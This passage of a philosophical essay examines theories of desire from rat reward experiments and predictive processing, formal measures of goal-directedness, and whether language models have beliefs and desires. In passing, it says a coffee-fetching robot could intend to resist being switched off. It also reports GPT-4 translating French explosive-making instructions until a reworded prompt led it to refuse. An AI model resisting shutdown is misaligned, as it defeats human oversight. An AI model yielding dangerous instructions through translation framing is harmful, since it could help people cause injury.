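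The 17 people in the experiment did something in between. They tended to repeat a choice that had won, but how much depended on whether they had reached the winning pair by the usual route. The model that fitted their choices best mixed the two methods, with a median weight of 61 per cent on the model-free scores and 39 per cent on model-based calculation. Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine, reflected both methods in proportions that matched each person's choices, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free prediction errors. The two methods may therefore not be separate systems.

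A model-free score fits awkwardly into the belief-desire model. It moves the person to choose A, as a desire would, and it changes with the evidence, as a belief would. But the score doesn't represent the money separately from the chance of getting it, so one can't change how much she values the money and leave the rest of the score as it was. If she chose A because of its score alone, it would be misleading to say she wanted the money and believed A was the way to get it.

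The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) indicate that planning doesn't improve performance in this task. People therefore had little to gain by planning, and the result doesn't show that they act on such scores 61 per cent of the time. Model-free scores also seem to differ from habits. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, while reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In an exploratory analysis, Gera and colleagues even found that model-free learning was associated with more goal-directed behaviour.

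### Wanting without liking

The devaluation test does not separate a rat's attraction to food from its enjoyment of eating it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that the brain produces the two in different ways. After reviewing the evidence and testing rats whose dopamine they had depleted, they rejected two common views, that dopamine produces pleasure and that it enables animals to learn what is rewarding. They proposed instead that dopamine gives rewards and the cues associated with them **incentive salience**, which makes them attractive and hard to ignore. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire, and call the pleasure of getting the reward "liking".

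A cue's effect on motivation also depends on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested that a cue for food strongly motivates a hungry animal but has little effect on a full one. One possible explanation is that the animal remembers how good food tastes when it is hungry.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, briefly put a metal lever into rats' cages and always followed it with a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats' sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had no memory of tasting such strong salt without disgust.

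Rats short of sodium also enjoy salt much more, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) notes, so this isn't a case of "wanting" something without "liking" it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that the taste of salt normally lowers the activity of rats' dopamine neurons but causes a burst of activity when the rats lack sodium. Strikingly, the lever attracted the rats before they could discover that they would enjoy the salt.

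Hume thought that people are drawn to things when they expect pleasure from them. The experiment shows that attraction needn't be based on remembered pleasure. A follower of Hume could reply that the lack of sodium made the rats expect to enjoy the salt, perhaps through some innate mechanism. The rats' behaviour doesn't rule this out, but there is no independent evidence that they had this expectation.

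Addiction is a harder case for Hume. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite studies in which people felt a strong compulsion to take a drug even though they expected it to be unrewarding. If these people are right about what they expect, they want something from which they expect no pleasure.

This evidence is less of a problem for Sinhababu's theory, on which a person feels pleasure when the object of her desire comes to seem more likely. An addict might expect no enjoyment from the drug and still feel delighted when the dealer rings. But if "wanting" can occur without even this kind of pleasure, Sinhababu must either deny that it is a desire, and accept that people sometimes act without one, or count it as a desire and accept that pleasure isn't essential to desire. The second option moves his theory back towards the thin sense of "desire".

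The salt experiment also challenges the belief half of the model. The lever signalled salt, but gnawing it did not produce any, so the rats' behaviour is hard to explain by a belief about means. By contrast, Dickinson and Balleine found that when rats become less hungry, they may keep pressing a lever that delivers food until they have eaten the food in their new state and learned how good it is now. The rats in the salt experiment needed no such experience. So "wanting" in Berridge and Robinson's sense may be quite different from the desire that combines with a belief to produce goal-directed action. For example, someone can plan to avoid a café because she knows the coffee keeps her awake, and still feel drawn towards the door by the smell.

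### Desire as what the brain counts as a reward

Timothy Schroeder (not Mark Schroeder, who wrote *Slaves of the Passions*) bases his theory of desire on reward learning. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he distinguishes three things that philosophers and scientists associate with desire: motivation, pleasure and reward. He argues that only reward is essential to desire, and that motivation and pleasure are its typical effects.

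A programmer can choose the reward r in the formula for model-free learning, but in an animal, something has to determine which events count as rewards. On Schroeder's theory, someone wants p for its own sake if her brain treats p as a reward, meaning that representing p as true tends to produce the signal that drives this kind of learning. He identifies this signal in humans with the release of dopamine. For example, if a father wants his daughter to be happy, the news that she is happy tends to produce this signal in him.

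Schroeder's theory allows for desires that have no effect on action. People can want their team to have won a match that is already over, although they can't change the result. This is awkward for Smith's account of desire as a disposition to bring something about, but Schroeder can say that news of a win would still act as a reward. He can also believe depressed people who say they care about things they can't get themselves to do, since in his view people can still have a desire when its usual effect on motivation is missing.

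Reward learning also produces habits, which on this theory are not themselves desires. *The Addict in Us all* reports Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly's point that bad habits can tip the balance against an addict who is trying to stop, for instance by leading her to places where drugs are easy to get. She may go to these places without wanting to be there.

If Berridge and Robinson are right that dopamine isn't responsible for learning what is rewarding, Schroeder has picked the wrong signal. He could look for another one, but he would lose much of the evidence for his theory. The salt experiment is easier for him to accommodate. The lever attracted the rats before they had learned anything new about salt, but Schroeder doesn't say that a desire requires prior learning. For him, it is enough that the taste of salt would now act as a reward, and the burst of activity in the dopamine neurons fits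 this.

A more philosophical objection is that wanting and learning seem to be different. We can imagine an animal that hunts for food, chooses sensible routes to it and stops when it is full, but never changes its behaviour as a result of success. It seems odd to deny that this animal wants food. Schroeder can answer that he is describing what desire turns out to be, much as chemists discovered what water is, and that our first reactions to imaginary animals are a poor guide. That would be a good answer if scientists agreed that a single reward system lies behind everything we call wanting, but the differences between "wanting", "liking" and goal-directed choice give some reason to doubt that one does.

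### Predictions instead of desires

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain has no need for desires as a separate kind of state. According to **predictive processing**, the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and tries to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and the signals that arrive. It can change a prediction, which amounts to perceiving, or move the body so that the prediction comes true, which defenders call **active inference**. On this view, a hungry rat presses the lever because it expects not to be hungry and acts to fulfill that expectation.

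An agent of this kind could apparently satisfy itself by sitting in a dark room and predicting darkness. Defenders reply that animals have built-in predictions about themselves, such as that they will be fed, which the dark room would soon contradict. The philosopher Andy Clark defends the theory in "Beyond Desire?" (2019). Yon and colleagues describe this position as the view that desires emerge from webs of such prior beliefs. Clark has called the result a "desert landscape" because it contains predictions but no separate goals or rewards.

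Yon and colleagues object that one state cannot serve as both a belief and a desire. Suppose your hand is by your side and you want to grasp a mug. According to the theory, your brain predicts that your hand is already at the mug, and your muscles then move it there. The brain has to give this false prediction more weight, or "precision", than the evidence that your hand is still by your side. Otherwise it would correct the prediction instead of moving your hand. But giving the prediction more weight means giving the evidence less, so you should lose track of your hand as it moves. But people can watch their hands and correct a reach when something knocks it off course.

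They add that some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. This is easy to describe if wanting and expecting are different states. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) applies the objection to speech, which also depends on monitoring a movement while making it, and treats it as a reason to doubt that one kind of prediction is enough.

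One response is to give some predictions priority over others. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) call these predictions "first priors" and think that a person's desires depend on this priority, which explains why she acts on the predictions instead of revising them. But a prediction that resists revision and leads her to change the world has the role philosophers have usually given to desire.

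Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reply more directly in "Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology" (2022). They distinguish models of how the brain controls movement from models of how people decide what to do. In the decision models, one probability distribution represents what the agent expects to happen if it follows a plan, and another represents the outcomes it prefers. Both are "beliefs" in the mathematical sense, but only the first is a belief in the everyday sense. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) also describes active inference models as covering both beliefs and preferences.

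A simplified example shows how this works. Let Q(o) be the probability of an outcome o if the rat follows a plan, and let P(o) be how strongly the rat prefers that outcome, written as if it were a probability. These models score the plan partly by the difference between the two:

D = Σ Q(o) × ln[Q(o) / P(o)]

A lower D means a better plan. Suppose pressing the lever gives the rat a 0.9 chance of food, and not pressing gives it a 0.1 chance. If the rat's preferences put 0.9 on food and 0.1 on no food, D is 0 for pressing and about 1.76 for not pressing, so the rat presses. If the food then makes it ill and its preferences change to 0.1 for food and 0.9 for no food, the scores swap. The rat stops pressing, although it still expects the lever to deliver food.

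This version of active inference passes the devaluation test because it represents the rat's expectations separately from its preferences. This separation also answers the objection that the theory has no room for desires, but it requires abandoning the most radical claim that Clark and others made for the theory. Expressing both quantities as probabilities doesn't make them the same kind of state, just as a shopping list and a record of purchases are different kinds of list even when they contain the same words.

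## Inferring a machine's goals from its behaviour

The experimenters who spoiled the rats' food already knew that hungry rats want to eat. Someone watching an unfamiliar machine may not know what goals it has, or whether it has any. Looking inside it may not help, because a trained neural network can contain billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a belief or a desire.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict a system's behaviour without looking inside it, which he called the **intentional stance**. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

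*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances using examples adapted from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far simpler to describe from the intentional stance, as wanting to win, than mechanically, as a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

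Interpretationists think that having beliefs and desires consists in being explainable in terms of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that Dennett counts such an attribution only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This is his answer to the worry that interpretationism would give thermometers beliefs.

People disagree about how much a successful attribution shows about the machine. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), the usefulness of treating AI systems as intentional agents is at least good evidence that they are. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treating them this way is a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like, so claims about a machine's intentional states need independent support.

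The case for attributing a goal to a machine depends largely on how widely the resulting predictions hold. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, a network that had only learned which moves suit which positions would presumably keep playing for territory, much as overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food that made them ill. The hypothesis that the network wants to win would predict its moves well only under the old rules.

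### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a comparison between two hypotheses. A "device" responds directly to its inputs according to some rule. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. If we consider the two hypotheses equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

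They tried this in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares where a yellow triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this world wants to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses each move based only on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which still allows over 100 trillion possible rules for choosing moves.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, ln M_g was −11.31 and ln M_d was −18.16. M_g was therefore about 940 times larger than M_d, and the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was much more probable.

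A system doesn't have to be competent to be classified as an agent. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as one because the balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. This looked more like the behaviour of a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change their goals.

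These results depend on which goals and rules an observer considers. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device. If we allowed every possible rule, one of them would combine a goal with a procedure for planning how to reach it, so the device hypothesis could never do much worse than the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is relative to the observer.

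The experimenters could also steer the triangle along any path. A probability of 0.999 therefore means that a goal explains the path well, but the goal may belong to the person steering. The gridworld test assumes most of the belief-desire model. It treats the agent as knowing the layout of the grid and being fairly good at finding routes, and tests only whether it has a desire and for which balloon.

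### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal, rather than asking whether the system is an agent. Their measure is how much better we can predict the behaviour by supposing that the system pursues a given utility function than by supposing that it acts at random.

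To avoid assuming that the system is good at getting what it wants, they consider every level of competence. For a single choice, the probability of an action a at competence β is:

P_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The sum covers all the available actions. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. Apart from its level of success, the predicted behaviour is as random as possible, so MacDermott and colleagues call their measure **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG. With n actions available, it is:

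MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

E stands for the average over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, they add up the terms for each decision.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right, going towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The value of β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour is ln 2, which gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

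For longer tasks, a program finds the best β iteratively. It calculates how an agent with the current β would behave, and compares that agent's expected utility with the real system's. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if the real system does worse, until the two utilities match. If the system's utility function is unknown, the program can adjust it along with β.

The score measures how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that its success was not accidental, rather than how badly the system wants something. In a second gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by adding more squares that counted as reaching it. A perfect agent's score for that goal fell, because more ways of behaving would now have succeeded by accident.

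The measure also does not separate intrinsic from instrumental desires. Suppose a mouse can affect whether it eats tomorrow only through where it sleeps tonight. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for where it sleeps as for eating. Someone with only the scores could not tell that the mouse cared about the sleeping place only as a means to eating.

The calculation also assumes that the system has accurate beliefs about how its actions affect the world. A mouse that badly wanted cheese but could not tell left from right might score 0. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioural measures in general, since a system may fail consistently because it lacks an ability. The paper proposes examining the system's internal representations as well.

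A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could mark such scores with a minus sign. But the sign would show only that the mouse gets less cheese than it would by chance, which could be because it dislikes cheese or because it loves cheese but always chooses the worst way to get it.

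### One policy, several explanations

Every choice depends on both belief and desire, so Ramsey had to find a way to separate the two. Choices also depend on how reliably people act on their beliefs and desires. A woman who wants coffee and knows that the café is open may still walk past because she is lost in thought. The representation theorems of decision theory avoid this difficulty by assuming that her preferences are consistent.

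McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that behaviour reveals little about a system's goals if its beliefs are unknown. They describe a system's supposed mental state as an imagined environment that includes a condition for success, and ask whether the system's behaviour would be optimal there. Every system has at least one description of this kind. We can say that a stone believes it will succeed whatever it does, so lying still is as good as anything else, or that it believes any movement would ruin its chances, so lying still is its only good option. They are happy with this result because they regard the intentional stance as a choice observers make. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), also says there are likely to be many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

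*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) instead varies how rational the system is. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to anything that acts. A **policy** π specifies what the system does in every situation. A **planner** p turns a reward function R into a policy, and it includes all the system's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward together explain the policy if p(R) = π.

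Suppose we know the mouse's policy completely, and it always goes towards the cheese. Let R_π be a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the mouse does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations of the policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the mouse is like |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest reward | R_π | Rational, and wants to do exactly what it does |
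| Choose the action with the lowest reward | −R_π | Anti-rational, with the opposite preferences |
| Follow π whatever the reward | 0 | Has no preferences |

All three produce the same behaviour in every situation. More observation cannot help, because we have already assumed we know everything the mouse would do. The same reversal works for more natural explanations. If someone says the mouse wants cheese and plans well, we can say instead that it hates cheese and plans as badly as possible.

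It is natural to reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. A program that produces any successful explanation can also produce the policy, with a short addition that applies the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy.
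2. A program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce any of the three explanations in the table.
3. So those three are about as simple as any explanation can be.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also makes the description only slightly longer. The claim that someone wants the opposite of everything she seems to want is therefore about as simple as the claim that she wants those things.

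The argument assumes a programming language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the three in the table. An accurate account of someone's desires and mistakes would have to include many details. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

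People nevertheless explain one another's behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which no one could have learned from behaviour alone. They compare this to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since what someone wants is a fact about that person and need not be what ought to happen.

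Dennett's assumption that the system is rational is a normative assumption. It rules out the anti-rational mouse, but not the mouse that wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues rule out the second explanation by considering only goals about outcomes, such as getting the cheese, and not goals about the actions themselves. Otherwise any system without randomness could get the highest possible score for goal-directedness. For the same reason, they say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

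I doubt that a mouse that always goes to the cheese could hate cheese and be completely anti-rational. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, as Michael Smith thinks, a state that always leads the mouse to cheese is not a hatred of cheese. Functionalists could give a similar answer, since they define desires by what they do. But this reply helps much less with someone who sometimes acts on her desires and sometimes acts against them. A woman who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may be failing to do what she wants most. Both explanations are familiar, and each requires a view about when her behaviour reveals her desires.

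### Whether the observer supplies the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

In some of their examples, nothing the system does affects whether the goal is achieved. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random gets as much cheese as any other mouse, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed towards cheese. This isn't a serious problem for MEG, because every mouse scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and it is reasonable that behaviour in such a grid provides none.

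A better objection is that the score can depend on how finely the observer describes the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not go to the cheese if it had to wait to eat it. The observer has to choose one of these descriptions before calculating anything.

Adding a second mouse makes the calculation harder. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it believes about the other's plans. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that models of such interactions quickly become too large to compute, and that a model that leaves them out will predict badly.

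These objections show that there is no single number for how goal-directed something is. But two observers who agree on the possible goals and the environment will both calculate 0.19 for the mouse. They can also test some of the finer descriptions, for example by feeding the mouse first or offering it another kind of cheese. If no test would distinguish two descriptions, there may be nothing further to discover. People's mental states can be indefinite in the same way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes someone who says he left his keycard at home. It may be unclear whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat pocket.

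### Intended effects and side effects

Even when we know what a system wants, we may need to know which results of an action it intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define this using the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome O by doing action a if there is an alternative a′ that would be at least as good for the agent provided that O was guaranteed anyway:

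EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O fixed as a would have made it)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance payment has a utility of 10 for Bob, losing the garage has a utility of −3, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage then has a utility of 7, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0.

If the insurers were going to pay Bob anyway, leaving the garage alone would have a utility of 10. He would no longer have a reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still have a utility of 0 and he would still start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

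Sometimes no single outcome explains a choice. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow us to guarantee several outcomes at once, whether or not she gives, but require the smallest set that removes her reason to give. This requirement excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

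Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans if it would skip that step were the result guaranteed. By the same test, it can also intend to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. Bratman also distinguishes what people intend from what they knowingly bring about, but he treats intention as a state separate from belief and desire. Ward and colleagues take the agent's beliefs and desires as given and infer its intentions from them.

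They also take for granted that the agent made a decision. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say that Louis did not intend this, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But Davidson's climber knew that loosening his grip would rid him of the other man. We can deny that he intended to be rid of him only if we already know that his hand opened without his deciding to open it.

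A person may still be at fault for a result she did not intend in this sense. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that the law also recognises **oblique intent**, which covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance may not want to kill the passengers, but English courts can treat oblique intent as sufficient for murder. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. Some may not predict the harm, since a model-free learner can become very good at a task without predicting the results of its actions.

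### Giving the system what it wants

Because observers often don't know a machine's beliefs or utility function, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the machine changes what it does. This resembles the devaluation test for rats, except that the experimenter guarantees the outcome instead of making it worthless. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the machine always does what is best for it, however we change its environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

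Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During one program's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the program, it still carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so they conclude that this program intended to get the coin.

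The test is harder to interpret when guaranteeing an outcome might also change what else the system believes. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning the explosive may have changed what GPT-4 believed the text was about, or made avoiding harm matter more to it than being helpful.

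Smith and colleagues argue that such cases are hard to settle because both the beliefs and the desires of a language model are uncertain. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates, so we can use their actions to infer what they believe. One could say that a language model wants to reduce its errors in training, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that an animal wants to spread its genes. Evolution may favour animals that spread their genes, but this doesn't mean the animals think about doing so.

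A language model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the wording of a prompt, and the model may treat a described situation as a role to play. An experimenter who tries to change one belief may therefore change several, or lead the model to role-play. In a conversation, the model can act only by producing more text. If someone says that his keycard is at home and then reaches into his bag for it, his action shows that he believes otherwise, but a chatbot that contradicts itself has only made two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which operate software or write code may provide better evidence, because their actions can conflict with their statements.

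## Whether language models have desires

A large language model, such as GPT-4, is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Its developers first train it to predict existing text, then to produce answers people rate highly. A chatbot such as ChatGPT picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A description of a person's neurons wouldn't mention beliefs or desires either, so their absence from this description doesn't show that a language model lacks them.

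In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Interpretationists care most about the dispositions, while representationalists also require the right internal states.

### Representing the world

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representations:

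- They carry information about the world.
- They affect what the system does.
- They take part in recognisable reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They came to carry information through something like natural selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what was on each of the 64 squares. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model did just as well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

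This helps answer the objection that a system trained to predict text can only repeat patterns in it. Keeping track of the board is a good way to predict the next move, just as knowing some physics helps predict the next word of a physics textbook. Another objection starts from Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change her beliefs when she meets strong evidence against them. Conversations do not change the numbers that training sets inside a language model, but the model can still take account of a correction for the rest of a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein see no special problem with the model losing the information afterwards, because people forget things too.

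The Othello model's internal states are at most something like beliefs. They register where the pieces are, but they give us no reason to think the model wants to win.

### Acting on a goal

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can act even though their only output is text. Engineers have connected language models to robot arms, one of which could pick out a bag of crisps on request. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that text alone is enough, since a person who did everything by typing would still have beliefs and desires.

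Better evidence comes from agents that write software. Such an agent may break a request into smaller tasks, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. We can naturally say that the agent believes the error is in a certain file, wants the program to work, and intends to carry out its written plan. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that an interpretationist would find this description natural, but they list three complications. The user supplies the agent's goal. The agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its behaviour depends on a mixture of training, hidden instructions and the user's wording, which may not form a single set of goals.

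The origin of the goal doesn't seem to matter much, since people often want something only because someone asked them for it. Lack of memory isn't decisive either, since a woman with amnesia can want coffee. The third complication, sensitivity to wording, is more serious. If we have to attribute a new set of desires whenever someone rewords the request, the desires explain very little. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive.

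### Starting from what chatbots appear to do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the evidence is much stronger. When asked for the capital of Spain, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answers Madrid. They take it as an observation that Claude has understood the question and answered it. They then argue that mental states come in networks, and that correct answers are evidence of knowledge and actions are evidence of goals. From these connections they conclude that chatbots have minds much like ours, with beliefs, desires and intentions.

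Cappelen and Dever present their case that language models have desires as an argument from evidence, not as a theory of what minds are. Philosophers have imagined systems that behave like people but understand nothing. Cappelen and Dever reply that the mere possibility of such systems doesn't defeat the evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we rightly suspect him, even though an innocent man could have been standing there.

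They also reject two quick arguments against chatbots having minds. The first is that a chatbot is "just" autocomplete. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but that doesn't show it is nothing more. The second is that chatbots make strange mistakes. Small children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever argue that if Claude answered questions without knowing anything, its long run of correct answers would be an unexplained fluke. But we can explain a pocket calculator's long run of correct answers without saying that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions, but their argument would then depend entirely on the original observation that Claude answers questions.

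To support that observation, Cappelen and Dever claim that people are excellent at telling which things have minds. We rarely mistake a pavement for a thinker or a dog for a machine. They consider the worry that people may be detecting something that usually accompanies a mind, such as being human, and accept that this method would be unreliable where one is present without the other. Language models are an obvious candidate for such a case. Developers train them on text written by people, so we would expect their output to resemble human writing whether or not the models have minds.

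The inference from answering to wanting is also weaker than the one from answering to knowing. If Claude answers intentionally, it wants to answer, in the thin sense of "want". But this doesn't show that it wants anything in Sinhababu's richer sense, which involves pleasure and displeasure.

Some sceptics doubt even the thin sense, saying that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless because it doesn't intend to communicate. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this is a claim about the chatbot's psychology, so it needs its own defence. They also mention the suggestion that the sentences could be meaningful without that intention if language models belong to our linguistic community.

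David Chalmers has proposed the more cautious terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief or desire, whether or not it really does. An interpretationist may think that being interpretable in this way is all there is to having a belief or desire. But Chalmers and the interpretationist can agree that it is worth testing how well the interpretation predicts what a model will do.

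### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this for belief in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models descriptions of cases in which something was unknown: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and the models answered 16 questions about every case.

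Three of the questions asked how likely something was, for example as a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. One of these simply asked for the decision, and the other 12 also specified when to say yes, in one of three ways. Suppose the threshold for saying yes is a 20 per cent chance of disease. The prompt might give that figure directly, or it might offer a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if she doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected value of 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. Or the prompt might set the penalty for missing a case at four times the penalty for a false alarm, which gives the same threshold.

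If a model has a belief about the patient, one number z should be enough to predict all 16 answers. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder used this formula:

logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here logit(z) is ln[z/(1 − z)], the logarithm of the odds. Smolin and Wilder estimated αⱼ and βⱼ for each question from some of the cases, requiring βⱼ to be positive so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. For a new patient, they worked out z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

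For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two kinds of case and two ways of describing the stakes, then applied it to the third of each. For the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

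Less capable models were harder to predict and more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. The nine models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and included versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Llama and Qwen.

For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the stronger models have beliefs about such cases. A representationalist will want to know what z corresponds to inside the model, which the experiment doesn't address. Even an interpretationist might want more evidence, because a simple program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with the threshold would pass the test perfectly. That program couldn't answer questions about werewolves, however, so the range of cases a model can handle matters as much as its accuracy.

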